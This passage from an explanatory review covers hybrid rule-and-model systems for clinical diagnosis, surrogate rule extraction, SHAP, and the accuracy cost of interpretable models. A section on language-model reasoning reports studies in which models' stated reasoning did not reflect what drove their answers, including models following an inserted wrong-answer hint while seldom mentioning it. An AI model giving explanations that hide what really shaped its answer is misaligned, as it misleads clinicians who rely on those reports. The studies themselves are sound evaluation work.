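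The kidney disease data gives better evidence for combining rules with a learned model. The rules alone were right about only 62% of patients, but they raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%, a gain of about one or two patients in a test set of 80. One rule diagnosed kidney disease whenever creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, was above 1.2. It correctly diagnosed a patient at 1.3 whom the model had cleared. But diagnosing everyone in this dataset with kidney disease would also be right about 62% of the time, so the rules may simply diagnose nearly everybody. That would help if the model's uncertain cases were mostly sick people.

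An override of this kind also depends on the confidence score, and the reported scores are odd. In one autism case, the support vector machine's confidence was 0.01. With only two possible answers, the chosen one should have a confidence of at least 0.5, so the answer and the score probably came from separate calculations. Another model classifies a patient by the most similar past patients, normally five, and the rules never changed its results on any dataset. At least three of the five (60%) always support its answer, so its confidence may never have been low enough to trigger the rules. Developers should check how often their override is used before they count it as a safeguard.

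The rules can also produce an explanation that contradicts a correct diagnosis. In one breast cancer case, a neural network correctly predicted a malignant tumor with nearly 100% confidence, while the rules gave "benign". The system kept the network's answer but took its explanation from the rules, so a doctor would have read "malignant" next to an argument for "benign". Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge this limitation. If the explanation comes from rules that did not produce the answer, the system should at least check that the two agree.

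### Rules that confirm a ranked list

Rules can also make the final decision without contradicting the model. *A Hybrid AI and Rule-Based Decision Support System for Disease Diagnosis* (Maqsood, Sajid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for laboratory results in which a learned model first ranks 11 groups of diseases and a "normal" category. The software shows the doctor the ranking and suggests further tests. It then checks the new results against rules for 59 health conditions and assigns a diagnosis code if they meet every criterion of a rule. Each criterion consists of a test, a comparison, a value and a unit. The doctor can therefore read exactly why the software confirmed a disease, though she gets only a post-hoc explanation of the ranking.

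The learned model used records of 593,055 patients from 547 primary care centers in the United States. On patients held back from training, it ranked the right group first in 31.2% of cases and in the top five in 83.1%. With only twelve groups to choose from, always listing the five most common would succeed for about 65% of patients and always naming the most common one for about 17%, based on the researchers' counts for each group. The model clearly does better, but a doctor who followed up all five suggestions would order many unnecessary tests.

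Performance also varied by disease. The right group was in the top five for 94% of patients with upper respiratory infections, but for only 69% with type 2 diabetes, 53% with an underactive thyroid and 49% with ischemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The rules can make up for a poor ranking only if someone still orders the right test.

Maqsood and colleagues report no results for the rules or for the two parts together. A panel of physicians took the rules from clinical guidelines, but developers can introduce errors when they turn guidelines into code. The paper's table of disease groups seems to swap two diagnosis codes, giving abnormal blood fats the code for vitamin D deficiency and vice versa. This may be only a printing error, but a test of the rules would find this kind of mistake. All five researchers work for CureMD, the medical records company whose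 data they used, so an independent evaluation would be especially useful.

### A tool that answers yes, no or refer

The ADHD tool that Hildt discusses gives an answer only when the rules and the learned model agree. Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed it with a National Health Service trust in Yorkshire and describe it in *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis*. Its inputs are routine questionnaires on problems such as depression, anxiety and alcohol use, and scores from DIVA, a structured diagnostic interview for adult ADHD.

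The two parts work side by side. A decision tree learned from past patients gives yes or no. A rule base gives yes, no or "expert", meaning that a specialist should see the patient. The researchers wrote the rules with one international expert over three interviews, in which they outlined, refined and confirmed them. The general rules apply in order of priority:

1. If the interview scores are below a threshold, then no.
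2. If several indicators of other problems are present, then refer to a specialist.
3. If the interview scores are above the threshold, then yes.

The order of the rules settles conflicts between them. A patient with high interview scores, severe anxiety and signs of a personality disorder meets the conditions of both the second and third rules, and the tool refers her because those problems can look like ADHD. The tool then compares the rule base's answer with the decision tree's. If both are yes or both are no, the tool gives that answer. Otherwise, the patient sees a specialist, who also gets the tree's answer as a hint.

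Chen, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence*, retrained the tree on more patients and kept the rules.

| | 69 patients (2020) | 501 patients (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 34 (49%) | 308 (61%) |
| Got a yes or no | 35 | 193 |
| Correct yes or no answers | 32 (91%) | 161 (83%) |
| Reported accuracy | 95.7% | 93.6% |

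The reported accuracy counts every referral as correct, so a tool that referred everybody would score 100%. Reporting the referral rate and the accuracy of the remaining answers separately would be more informative. A referral can still be the right decision, and Hildt considers this third answer crucial because it avoids forcing an error-prone yes or no.

The tool's "no" answers were also more reliable than its "yes" answers. In the larger group, 109 of the 115 "no" answers were correct, but only 52 of the 78 "yes" answers were. The developers plan to have junior clinicians verify the clear cases. Without that check, a third of the people with a "yes" would get a wrong diagnosis, and the usual first treatment is a stimulant drug. A safer version of the tool could treat "no" as a fairly firm result and send every "yes" to a specialist, but it would then settle only 23% of cases.

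Requiring agreement between the two parts changed very little. Among the 501 patients, it withdrew 11 of the rule base's 204 answers, all of them "yes", and 6 of the 11 were wrong. In the group of 69, it withdrew three answers, all correct. This is probably because both parts depend on the same evidence. The retrained tree used only two inputs, the interview's attention scores for adulthood and childhood, and the rules also start from the interview. Methods that use the same scores tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a second opinion based on other information.

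The interview also limits how much time the tool can save, because specially trained senior clinicians must conduct it. Without the interview scores, the decision tree's accuracy in cross-validation was 61.7%, compared with 52.9% for always giving the more common answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that this was not good enough to encourage clinical testing.

The rule base alone was right in 92% of its yes and no answers in 2020 and in 81% in 2023. The 2020 figure probably overstates the rules' accuracy, since the researchers say they wrote them by trial and error and had only those 69 patients to check them against. Hildt also points out that rules from a single expert may contain that person's idiosyncrasies and recommends consulting more experts. She notes that the tool gives no confidence score, so a doctor cannot tell a borderline "yes" from an obvious one.

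A later study at the same service, *Integrating explainable AI with clinical features to enhance ADHD diagnostic understanding* (2025), used a learned model on 786 assessments, with post-hoc explanations instead of expert rules. The model was right for 77% of patients and had an AUROC of 0.82. It made a prediction for every patient, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the hybrid's 83%, which covers only the minority of patients the hybrid did not refer.

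### Deciding which to believe

Sometimes a rule should clearly overrule the model. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer of the lining of the womb. Guidelines place tumors with a POLE gene mutation in the low-risk group even if the cells look aggressive under the microscope. Few tumors have the mutation, and most tumors that look this aggressive are dangerous, so a model trained to reduce its average error can do well overall and still put these patients in the high-risk group. They might then get treatment they don't need.

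EndoGov uses separate components to summarize the tissue images, the molecular tests and the clinical record. A program then checks for findings that trigger a mandatory guideline rule. If it finds one, the rule determines the risk group. Otherwise, a language model weighs the evidence. On 541 patients, EndoGov was right 94.3% of the time and broke a mandatory rule in 0.93% of the cases where one applied. Using a different language model did not change how well the system followed these rules.

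EndoGov was 84.2% accurate on 95 patients from another dataset, compared with less than 31% for neural networks transferred without retraining. The correct answers for these patients came from the guidelines, which favors any system that applies the guidelines directly. Dai and colleagues therefore present the result as a test of whether the rules still work on new data, not as confirmation of the diagnoses.

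The EndoGov paper criticizes systems that apply rules only to a finished prediction, because the rules then cannot influence which evidence the system gathers or how confident it is. This criticism is fair for borderline cases, but for a confirmed POLE mutation, a simple override would give the same risk group. Both designs fail if the mutation is missing from the input, and most of EndoGov's remaining errors came from molecular findings that the earlier components had missed.

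The case for letting the diabetes rules overrule the network is weaker. The POLE rule assigns the risk group by definition, whereas the diabetes rule predicts a woman's outcome over five years, and the network predicted that slightly better when the two disagreed. Whether a rule should overrule a network therefore depends more on whether it defines the category or only estimates a risk than on whether it comes from a guideline.

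With either kind of rule, a reviewer needs to find the source of the conflict. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety check for mental-health chatbots in which clinicians write the rules and a program applies them to sixteen facts about a conversation. Anyone can recompute a decision from the named rule and the facts, so a reviewer can trace a disagreement with another judge to a wrong fact, the rule base or a different reading of what the rule was supposed to mean. For patient A, the reviewer would check whether 140 really was the two-hour glucose, whether the diabetes rule is suitable for someone like her, and whether "diabetes" in the rule means a current diagnosis or a future risk. The network offers no comparable list of things to check. The paper also notes that making rules inspectable does not show that they are clinically valid.

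Even correct rules can fail because hospital records are often misleading. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* gives the example of a medication list that records what a pharmacy dispensed, so the patient may not be taking the drugs. A rule that rejected a diagnosis because of a drug on that list would look well founded but could be wrong.

A hospital can measure whether the network or the rules are right more often by recording every disagreement and what the patient turned out to have. Collecting enough cases takes time. If the two disagreed about 5.5% of patients, as in the Pima data, 1,000 patients would produce 55 disagreements, and the estimate of how often the rules are right in these cases would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

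### When guidelines change

Developers can change a rule applied to a model's output without retraining the model. Dai and colleagues regard this as a strength of their design, since a new set of rules could adapt it to another cancer. However, someone still has to write those rules by hand, and when a guideline changes, rules learned from data have to be learned again from patients diagnosed under the new one.

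Changing a rule can also create new conflicts with the network. Suppose a new guideline lowers the glucose cutoff in the diabetes rule from 126 to 120. A woman with a BMI of 31 and a glucose of 122 used to be in the gray zone, where the system accepted the network's prediction of "healthy." Now the rule's diagnosis is diabetes, so the system flags, withholds or replaces the network's prediction. If the guideline also changed who gets the diagnosis, the network would keep predicting by the old criteria until developers retrained it on new records. A sudden rise in disagreements after an update may mean that the model is out of date or that somebody mistyped the new cutoff.

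According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, hospitals often neglect this maintenance, and even the most advanced institutions report difficulty keeping their systems current. Part of the problem used to be technical. *Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring* explains that programmers wrote earlier rules directly into the software's code, which made them hard to modify. The system it describes has a separate management program that lets staff add and update rules.

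*Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* proposes updating a rule base on chronic lung diseases every one or two years, because the main international guidelines change every year and others usually every two to three years. It also proposes correcting small inconsistencies whenever someone finds them. Only a few people may edit the rules, and the developers repeat their internal validation after each major update. In a hybrid system, that validation should include the learned model, because a new rule changes which of the model's predictions reach the doctor.

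## Rules extracted from a trained model

Developers can also extract rules from a black-box model after training it. These rules describe the model's behavior, whereas the rules in the designs described so far came from experts, guidelines or patient data. The description can be exact or approximate, and a doctor reading it needs to know which.

### Fitting a surrogate tree

The usual method is to imitate the black box with a simpler model, which researchers call a surrogate. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the steps are:

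1. Train the black box as usual, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on a set of patient records and save its answers. The records don't need known diagnoses.
3. Fit a small decision tree to predict those answers instead of the patients' real diagnoses.
4. Turn each path through the tree, from the first split to a final group, into an if-then rule.
5. Run both models on new records and count how often they agree. This share is the fidelity.

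Like the search for hybrid rule sets, this needs only the black box's answers, so it also works on a commercial product.

Suppose a neural network predicts diabetes, and its surrogate predicts diabetes if glucose is above 121 and BMI is above 29, and predicts healthy otherwise. The two give the same prediction for 92 of 100 new patients.

| | Tree: diabetes | Tree: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Network: diabetes | 23 | 7 |
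| Network: healthy | 1 | 69 |

The tree has a fidelity of 92%, but a tree that called everybody healthy would have 70%. Among the 30 patients whom the network flags, the tree gives the same diagnosis for only 23, or 77%. If the network gives Patient C a 55% probability of diabetes, she is one of the other seven, because the tree classifies anyone with a glucose of 115 as healthy. Her doctor would then see a diagnosis of diabetes next to rules that classify her as healthy, the same kind of contradiction as in Wielinga and Heyninck's breast cancer case. The software could avoid this by comparing the two answers and reporting that it has no explanation for her.

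The hospital could instead retire the network and use the tree. Every explanation would then be exact, and the eight disagreements would matter only for accuracy. Because there are only two possible answers, either the network or the tree is right about each of the eight patients. If the network is right about five and the tree about three, the tree is two percentage points less accurate overall. At 92% fidelity, their accuracy can't differ by more than eight points.

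Even for the other 92 patients, the tree and the network may have given the same answer for different reasons. If the network flagged a woman because of her age and the tree flagged her because of her glucose, they would still count as agreeing.

### Translating a model exactly

A model made of decision trees doesn't need a surrogate model. Gómez-Valadés, Martínez-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of mild cognitive impairment through neuropsychological tests in population screenings*, trained 11 trees to detect a decline in memory or thinking that can precede Alzheimer's disease. They turned every final group in the trees into a rule and added the rules to an ontology, which formally defines tests, mental abilities, brain areas and the relations between them.

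Under one rule, stated roughly, a tree votes for impairment if a shape-copying score is at most 9.5, a complex-figure score is above 14.75 and at most 24.5, and a number-connecting test takes more than 32.5 seconds. Another rule adds up the votes. The votes have 100% fidelity to the original trees by construction, but the translation drops some detail. The original tree gave this group an 81% probability of impairment, and the first rule keeps only the vote.

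The system makes a diagnosis if at least two of its 11 rules vote for it, because the researchers wanted to miss few cases. This cutoff gave a sensitivity of 89.6% and a precision of 65.4%, compared with 63.0% and 87.5% for a majority vote. A doctor can trace every vote, but may find that two rules voted for a person's diagnosis and nine voted against it.

The system scored 0.830 on F2, which favors sensitivity over precision, just behind a larger set of similar trees (0.832). Its accuracy was 77.5%, well below a random forest's 84.5%. All these scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers treated the 520 assessments as independent even though they came from 233 people. The same person may therefore have appeared in both the training and the test data.

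The rules also show where data are missing. Of 354 new assessments, the system diagnosed 340. Nine of the other 14 contained no test results, and five lacked some results, so certain trees could not vote. In those five cases, the doctor could still count the remaining votes. Two votes for impairment would be enough to diagnose it, but fewer than two would not rule it out, because the missing votes might have been for impairment. Developers could translate a forest of 500 trees into rules the same way, but there would be too many rules for anyone to read.

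### Merging extracted rules with a clinical protocol

Because extracted rules have the same form as guideline rules, developers can put both in one rule base. Sirocchi and Montagna did this with the Pima data by fitting a surrogate tree to a neural network, trying trees with 5 to 20 rules, and giving the two diabetes rules priority over the extracted ones. They also merged the two rules with an ordinary decision tree. They checked fidelity but did not publish a value for it.

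| | Diabetic women missed | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diabetes rules alone | 43.3% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Neural network | 25.5% | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Rules extracted from the network | 27.5% | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Extracted rules plus the two rules | 24.9% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| Decision tree | 28.7% | 58.2% | 72.1% |
| Decision tree plus the two rules | 23.2% | 58.3% | 72.6% |

The two rules alone have the highest accuracy only because the researchers counted everyone in the gray zone as healthy. Adding the two rules to the extracted rules found about 7 more of the 268 diabetic women and raised about 5 more false alarms. Adding them to the decision tree found about 15 more women and raised about 10 more false alarms. Once merged with the two rules, the extracted rules missed about as many diabetic women as the network they came from but raised roughly 22 more false alarms, a fairly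 modest increase for a system that a doctor can read in full.

The gains were larger in a sister study by Montagna and Sirocchi, *Hybrid Personal Medical Digital Assistant Agents*, which extracted rules from gradient boosting, a model made of many small decision trees that correct each other's errors. Adding the protocol raised sensitivity from 56% to 66% for the extracted rules and from 58% to 71% for a single decision tree. About 27 fewer women went undiagnosed with the rules and 35 fewer with the tree, reductions of 23% and 32%, although the paper describes both as at least 25%. The rules in this study missed more women to begin with, which left more room for the protocol to help.

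Extracted rules can also give patient C a readable answer. Sirocchi and Montagna extracted six rules from a network that already had the two diabetes rules built in. For a woman with her BMI and glucose, they predict diabetes if she is over 40 and her family-history score is above 0.65, a plausible score if her mother and both sisters have the disease. But only 23 of the 75 women counted under this rule developed diabetes, a smaller share than in the whole dataset. "Diabetes" here means a higher risk than that of similar women with less family history, 13% of whom developed it. The network predicts diabetes even at a fairly low risk because its training gave missed cases extra weight.

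The six published rules also have a gap, which readers can find by checking the conditions and adding up the counts. No rule covers women like patient C who have a high family-history score but are 40 or younger, yet the counts add up to all 768 women. The 75 women therefore probably include younger ones, and the age condition may be a mistake.

Sirocchi and Montagna then built the extracted rules into new networks. One rule predicted diabetes for women with lower glucose but a BMI above 40.75. Adding it to a plain network raised sensitivity from 76.5% to 82.5% but lowered precision from 64.3% to 60.9%. Adding all four extracted diabetes rules at once brought almost no gain.

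Somebody therefore has to choose which rules to keep, and simple criteria can go wrong. Montagna and Sirocchi tried keeping every rule that missed no diabetic women. A rule that concludes "diabetes" can never miss one, so this let in a rule that misclassified both women it covered. Another criterion, coverage of at least 5%, let in a rule that classified 244 women as healthy, including 53 with diabetes, whom the software in their design would congratulate on their low risk.

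### Feature attribution and why it is not a rule

SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, explains one prediction by splitting it among the patient's findings:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output, zⱼ is 1 if finding j is known and 0 if not, and φⱼ is that finding's contribution. When all findings are known, the sum equals the model's output for this patient. To calculate φⱼ, SHAP adds the findings in every possible order and averages how much the expected output changes when finding j is added. For complex models, the software usually estimates this average.

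Suppose the model is the diabetes rule, with an output of 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients have a BMI of at least 30, half have a glucose of at least 126, and the two are independent, so the average output is 0.25. Patient A meets both conditions. If her BMI is considered first, it adds 0.25 to the expected output, and her glucose then adds 0.5. In the opposite order, her glucose adds 0.25 and her BMI adds 0.5. Each finding's contribution is its average over the two orders, 0.375. The average output and the two contributions add up to the model's output for Patient A, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

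The doctor sees two equal bars on a chart. They don't show the cutoffs of 30 and 126, or that the answer would change to "healthy" if patient A's BMI were 29.9. SHAP doesn't recover the rule, even though the model consists of nothing else. The SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. If that group were patients at an obesity clinic, all with a BMI of at least 30, BMI would get 0 and glucose 0.5 for the same patient and model.

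*Interpretable Clinical Decision-Making Application for Etiological Diagnosis of Ventricular Tachycardia* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations with rules based on guidelines and expert knowledge. Ventricular tachycardia is a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on 1,305 patients to classify the cause as poor blood supply to the heart, another structural disease or neither. Its F1 score was 88.4%.

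SHAP ranked angina (chest pain from poor blood supply) and age as the most important findings, which matched the experts' rules. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around a single patient, produced different cutoffs and included findings the experts would not consider. Ten cardiologists and five medical informatics specialists rated SHAP and decision trees highest for clinical usability, ahead of written rules and LIME, though SHAP's charts were the hardest to read.

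The comparison was qualitative, and the single-patient explanations came from one patient whom the model had diagnosed correctly. A misdiagnosed patient would have been a better test. A chart can also agree with a guideline and still leave out what the model relied on, so agreement doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Rules written by a language model

A large language model can write the rules itself, so there is no black-box model to imitate. *Medical Heuristic Learning* gives a language model summary statistics from the training data, along with its own table of clinical cutoffs, and has it write a diagnostic program in Python. The software runs the program on the training patients and sends back examples of its errors, including patients the previous version diagnosed correctly. The language model makes a small edit, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the software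 keeps the version that did best on separate validation patients. That program diagnoses new patients without the language model.

One first draft of the rules found about 95% of the positive cases but cleared only about 15% of the others. After nine revisions the two rates were much better balanced, and a reviewer could read each change.

The researchers tested the method on predicting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on a private critical care database. Half of the test patients were positive, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

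| Data | Training patients | Written rules | Best of ten conventional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 68.8% |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% |
| Critical care | 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.9% |

The rules did best on the critical care data with very few patients, where the language model's medical knowledge could make up for the shortage of data. On the same data, they also worked when one group in the training set outnumbered the other by 50 to 1, an imbalance that made most other models give every patient the same answer. With plenty of data, conventional models were clearly better.

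On depression, the rules were barely better than guessing. The researchers emphasize F1 scores, and the rules' average F1 was between 0.587 and 0.623. A program that answered "yes" for everybody would score 0.667 on these balanced tests. The choice of language model also mattered. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5 got the highest F1 on depression, 0.664, with rules that found 90% of the people with depression but correctly ruled it out in only 19% of those without it.

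The researchers also simulated a change in how hospitals assess sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The language model revised its old rules using data from 40 new patients. The revised rules had higher sensitivity than rules written from scratch (89.1% versus 81.2%) but cleared a smaller share of healthy patients (28.7% versus 37.0%), and accuracy was about 59% for both. The main advantage of revising is that a hospital can see exactly which conditions in the rules changed.

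Each branch of the program has a comment giving a medical reason for it. The branch's condition determines the diagnosis, so it explains the result exactly, but the comment has no effect on the result. The software checks whether the code runs, not whether the medical reasons are correct. A doctor should therefore trust the conditions as a description of the program but check the comments.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong about the model

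The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user can't tell which cases those are. The eight patients in the surrogate example illustrate this problem. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related objection about medicine in 2021. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the concern that attribution methods show which findings influenced a prediction but not what the model learned about them, so a model that relies on a shortcut can seem to reason like a person.

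Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue this logically in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper co-written by Ghassemi and many others. If a surrogate matched the black box completely, the model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the surrogate. They conclude that a surrogate of a true black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

The argument is strong for single patients but weaker for whole models. Developers can measure how often the extracted rules give the same answer as the trained model, so at that level they can know how faithful the rules are. But they can't tell from a fidelity of 92% whether the rules and the model reach the same answer for the same reasons, which a doctor treating a patient needs to know.

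A surrogate tree that is wrong about 8% of patients can still be useful for auditing. Suppose it has a branch for an insulin level of zero, which in the Pima data means a missing value. The auditor can change that value in a few records, run the black box again and see whether its predictions change. If they do, the auditor has found a real fault. Otherwise, the check has taken only a few minutes. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging but object to using them to win users' trust. However, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the black box has no faults, because a fault that affects few patients may lie entirely within the 8% that the surrogate gets wrong.

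### Written reasoning from language models

Language models usually explain a diagnosis in prose, which is easier to read than a chart. But the same opaque model writes the explanation, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so grading the text for quality can't show whether it did. Researchers have to test this by changing something and observing the effect.

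Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug. In 72.9% of cases across 11 openly available models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. Accuracy also stayed the same when the written reasoning was corrupted or when the models weren't asked for any.

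The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the 197 edits they checked, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Afolabi and colleagues tested larger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. They blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the stated reasoning is unfaithful, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings and can still hold without one of them. Inconsistent reasoning across similar patients is another warning sign, and *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports it in language models even when their diagnoses are accurate.

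When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Newer models may do better, but referral letters often give a similar hint by naming a suspected disease. A doctor reading the model's explanation could not tell whether the diagnosis came from the symptoms or from the letter. She could find out by removing the suspected disease from the letter and running the case again.

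## What explainability costs in accuracy

Many of the hybrids described so far seem to lose little or no accuracy by keeping part of the diagnosis readable, but researchers disagree about whether that is typical. Many think readable models are usually less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the preprint of her 2019 paper, called it a myth that a readable model must always be less accurate.

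### The case for a trade-off and the case against it

The case for a trade-off starts from a simple fact about choosing models. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a list of at most five rules, and the restricted models are only some of those an algorithm could choose. Therefore

lowest error of any readable model ≥ lowest error of any model

If a disease depends on thirty interacting findings, five rules will miss part of the pattern, but a neural network might not. *Medical Heuristic Learning* describes this trade-off between explainability and accuracy as persistent in clinical practice. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares a readable score for hospital patients' risk of falling with XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting. The paper also states that black boxes often outperform readable models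 because they capture complex relationships.

The inequality applies to the best possible models, but developers have to train theirs on a limited number of patients. More flexible models more easily fit chance patterns in the data. With data from 768 women, a readable model can beat a neural network even if the best possible network would be more accurate.

Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of patients' ages, blood pressures and lab results. She writes that on such data, neural networks and random forests often perform no better than rule lists or logistic regression once developers have prepared the data well. If a pattern is strong enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it too.

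Rudin also blames unfair comparisons for the belief that explainable models are less accurate. A chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but it is not based on data and its axes have no units. She asks whether it would be fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. Older tree algorithms choose one split at a time, and she warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would do as well.

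Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can lead to higher accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using some records that dated back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit.

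Short models also need fewer inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130. If staff enter 1% of inputs wrongly, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

All this is a good reason to try a readable model first, but it doesn't show that one will always be good enough. Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but much of the data in the fields she lists, such as criminal justice, energy and finance, is in tables. Medical data often start as scans or notes, which somebody has to read before the information can go in a table.

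### Additive models and the asthma rule

The best-known medical evidence on the dispute comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset and a lead of about 0.02 on another. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

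The reason was that the project had also tested an algorithm that learns if-then rules, and it had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

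The researchers could delete the asthma rule, and they knew several ways to correct the neural networks' predictions for patients with asthma. They worried more about similar patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive treatment, and nobody could have seen whether a network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to the second of these datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 findings each, and tried a generalized additive model. This replaces each straight line in logistic regression with a curve learned from the data:

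score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The diabetes formula gives every extra point of BMI the same weight. An additive model could instead have a BMI curve that is flat up to 25 and steep from 25 to 35, and a doctor could see this on a graph.

An extended version adds terms for pairs of findings, each of which a doctor can read as a heat map. If the pair term for BMI and glucose added 0.3 to patient C's score, her probability of diabetes would rise from 26% to 33%. The algorithm first fits the curves for single findings, then ranks all the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps as many as improve predictions on held-out data. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data.

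The researchers also predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, using thousands of findings from hundreds of thousands of patients. The table gives the AUROC of each model.

| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
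| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

A difference of 0.01 in AUC means that the better model ranks one more pair of patients in a hundred correctly. The additive model with pairwise interactions beat the best black box by 0.008 on pneumonia and trailed it by 0.0002 on readmission, so choosing the readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy. Logistic regression trailed the best black box by 0.006 on pneumonia and 0.031 on readmission. Using it as the only readable model would have suggested a trade-off between readability and accuracy on readmission that disappears when the readable model fits better curves.

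The pneumonia test set includes only about 470 deaths, so each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.02, although differences between models tested on the same patients are more precise. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the additive method and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Caruana and colleagues didn't use the dataset on which the neural networks had led by 0.09. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the additive model is as accurate as the best of the old networks on the dataset they did use.

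The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but as a graph that anyone could inspect and change. Suppose the model would predict a 10% risk of death for a patient with asthma if it left out the asthma term, and that term is −0.3 in log-odds. With the term, the model predicts 7.6%. An expert can delete the term, which raises the prediction to 10%, or redraw it as +0.3, which raises the prediction to 13%.

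Such a repair would probably lower the model's AUROC slightly on the test data. The test patients got the same intensive care as the training patients, so asthma is associated with fewer deaths in both groups. Part of a black box's advantage over a repaired model could therefore come from patterns that help predict what happened but would harm patients if a hospital acted on them. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the original model is right for an insurer that wants to predict deaths, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

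Somebody still has to interpret the graphs. The pneumonia model has 56, and two more of them show a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before editing the model. The graph for heart rate looked odd because 91% of patients had a rate of zero. The data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal readings had been recorded as zero.

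### Other comparisons on tables

A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction models. Developers of readable models still cite it, for example in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026). The review is good evidence that a hospital shouldn't assume a black box will be better, but it doesn't rule out a difference for some diseases. In Caruana and colleagues' study, the gap was five times as large for readmission as for pneumonia.

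*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen kinds of readable model on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a descendant of Caruana and colleagues' additive models) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were reliably the best at predicting a quantity, such as length of stay. The ranking was much less consistent when the models predicted a category, as in diagnosis. The "interpretability tax" the paper reports is the longer training time for models that an algorithm has to make as small as possible, not a loss of accuracy. A hospital could easily accept that, since it trains a model rarely and uses it every day.

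*XNNTab* (2025) gives a better idea of the range. It compares black boxes with three models that its developers class as fully interpretable, using F1 averaged over the categories on seven general benchmark datasets. The table shows how far each interpretable model fell short of XGBoost.

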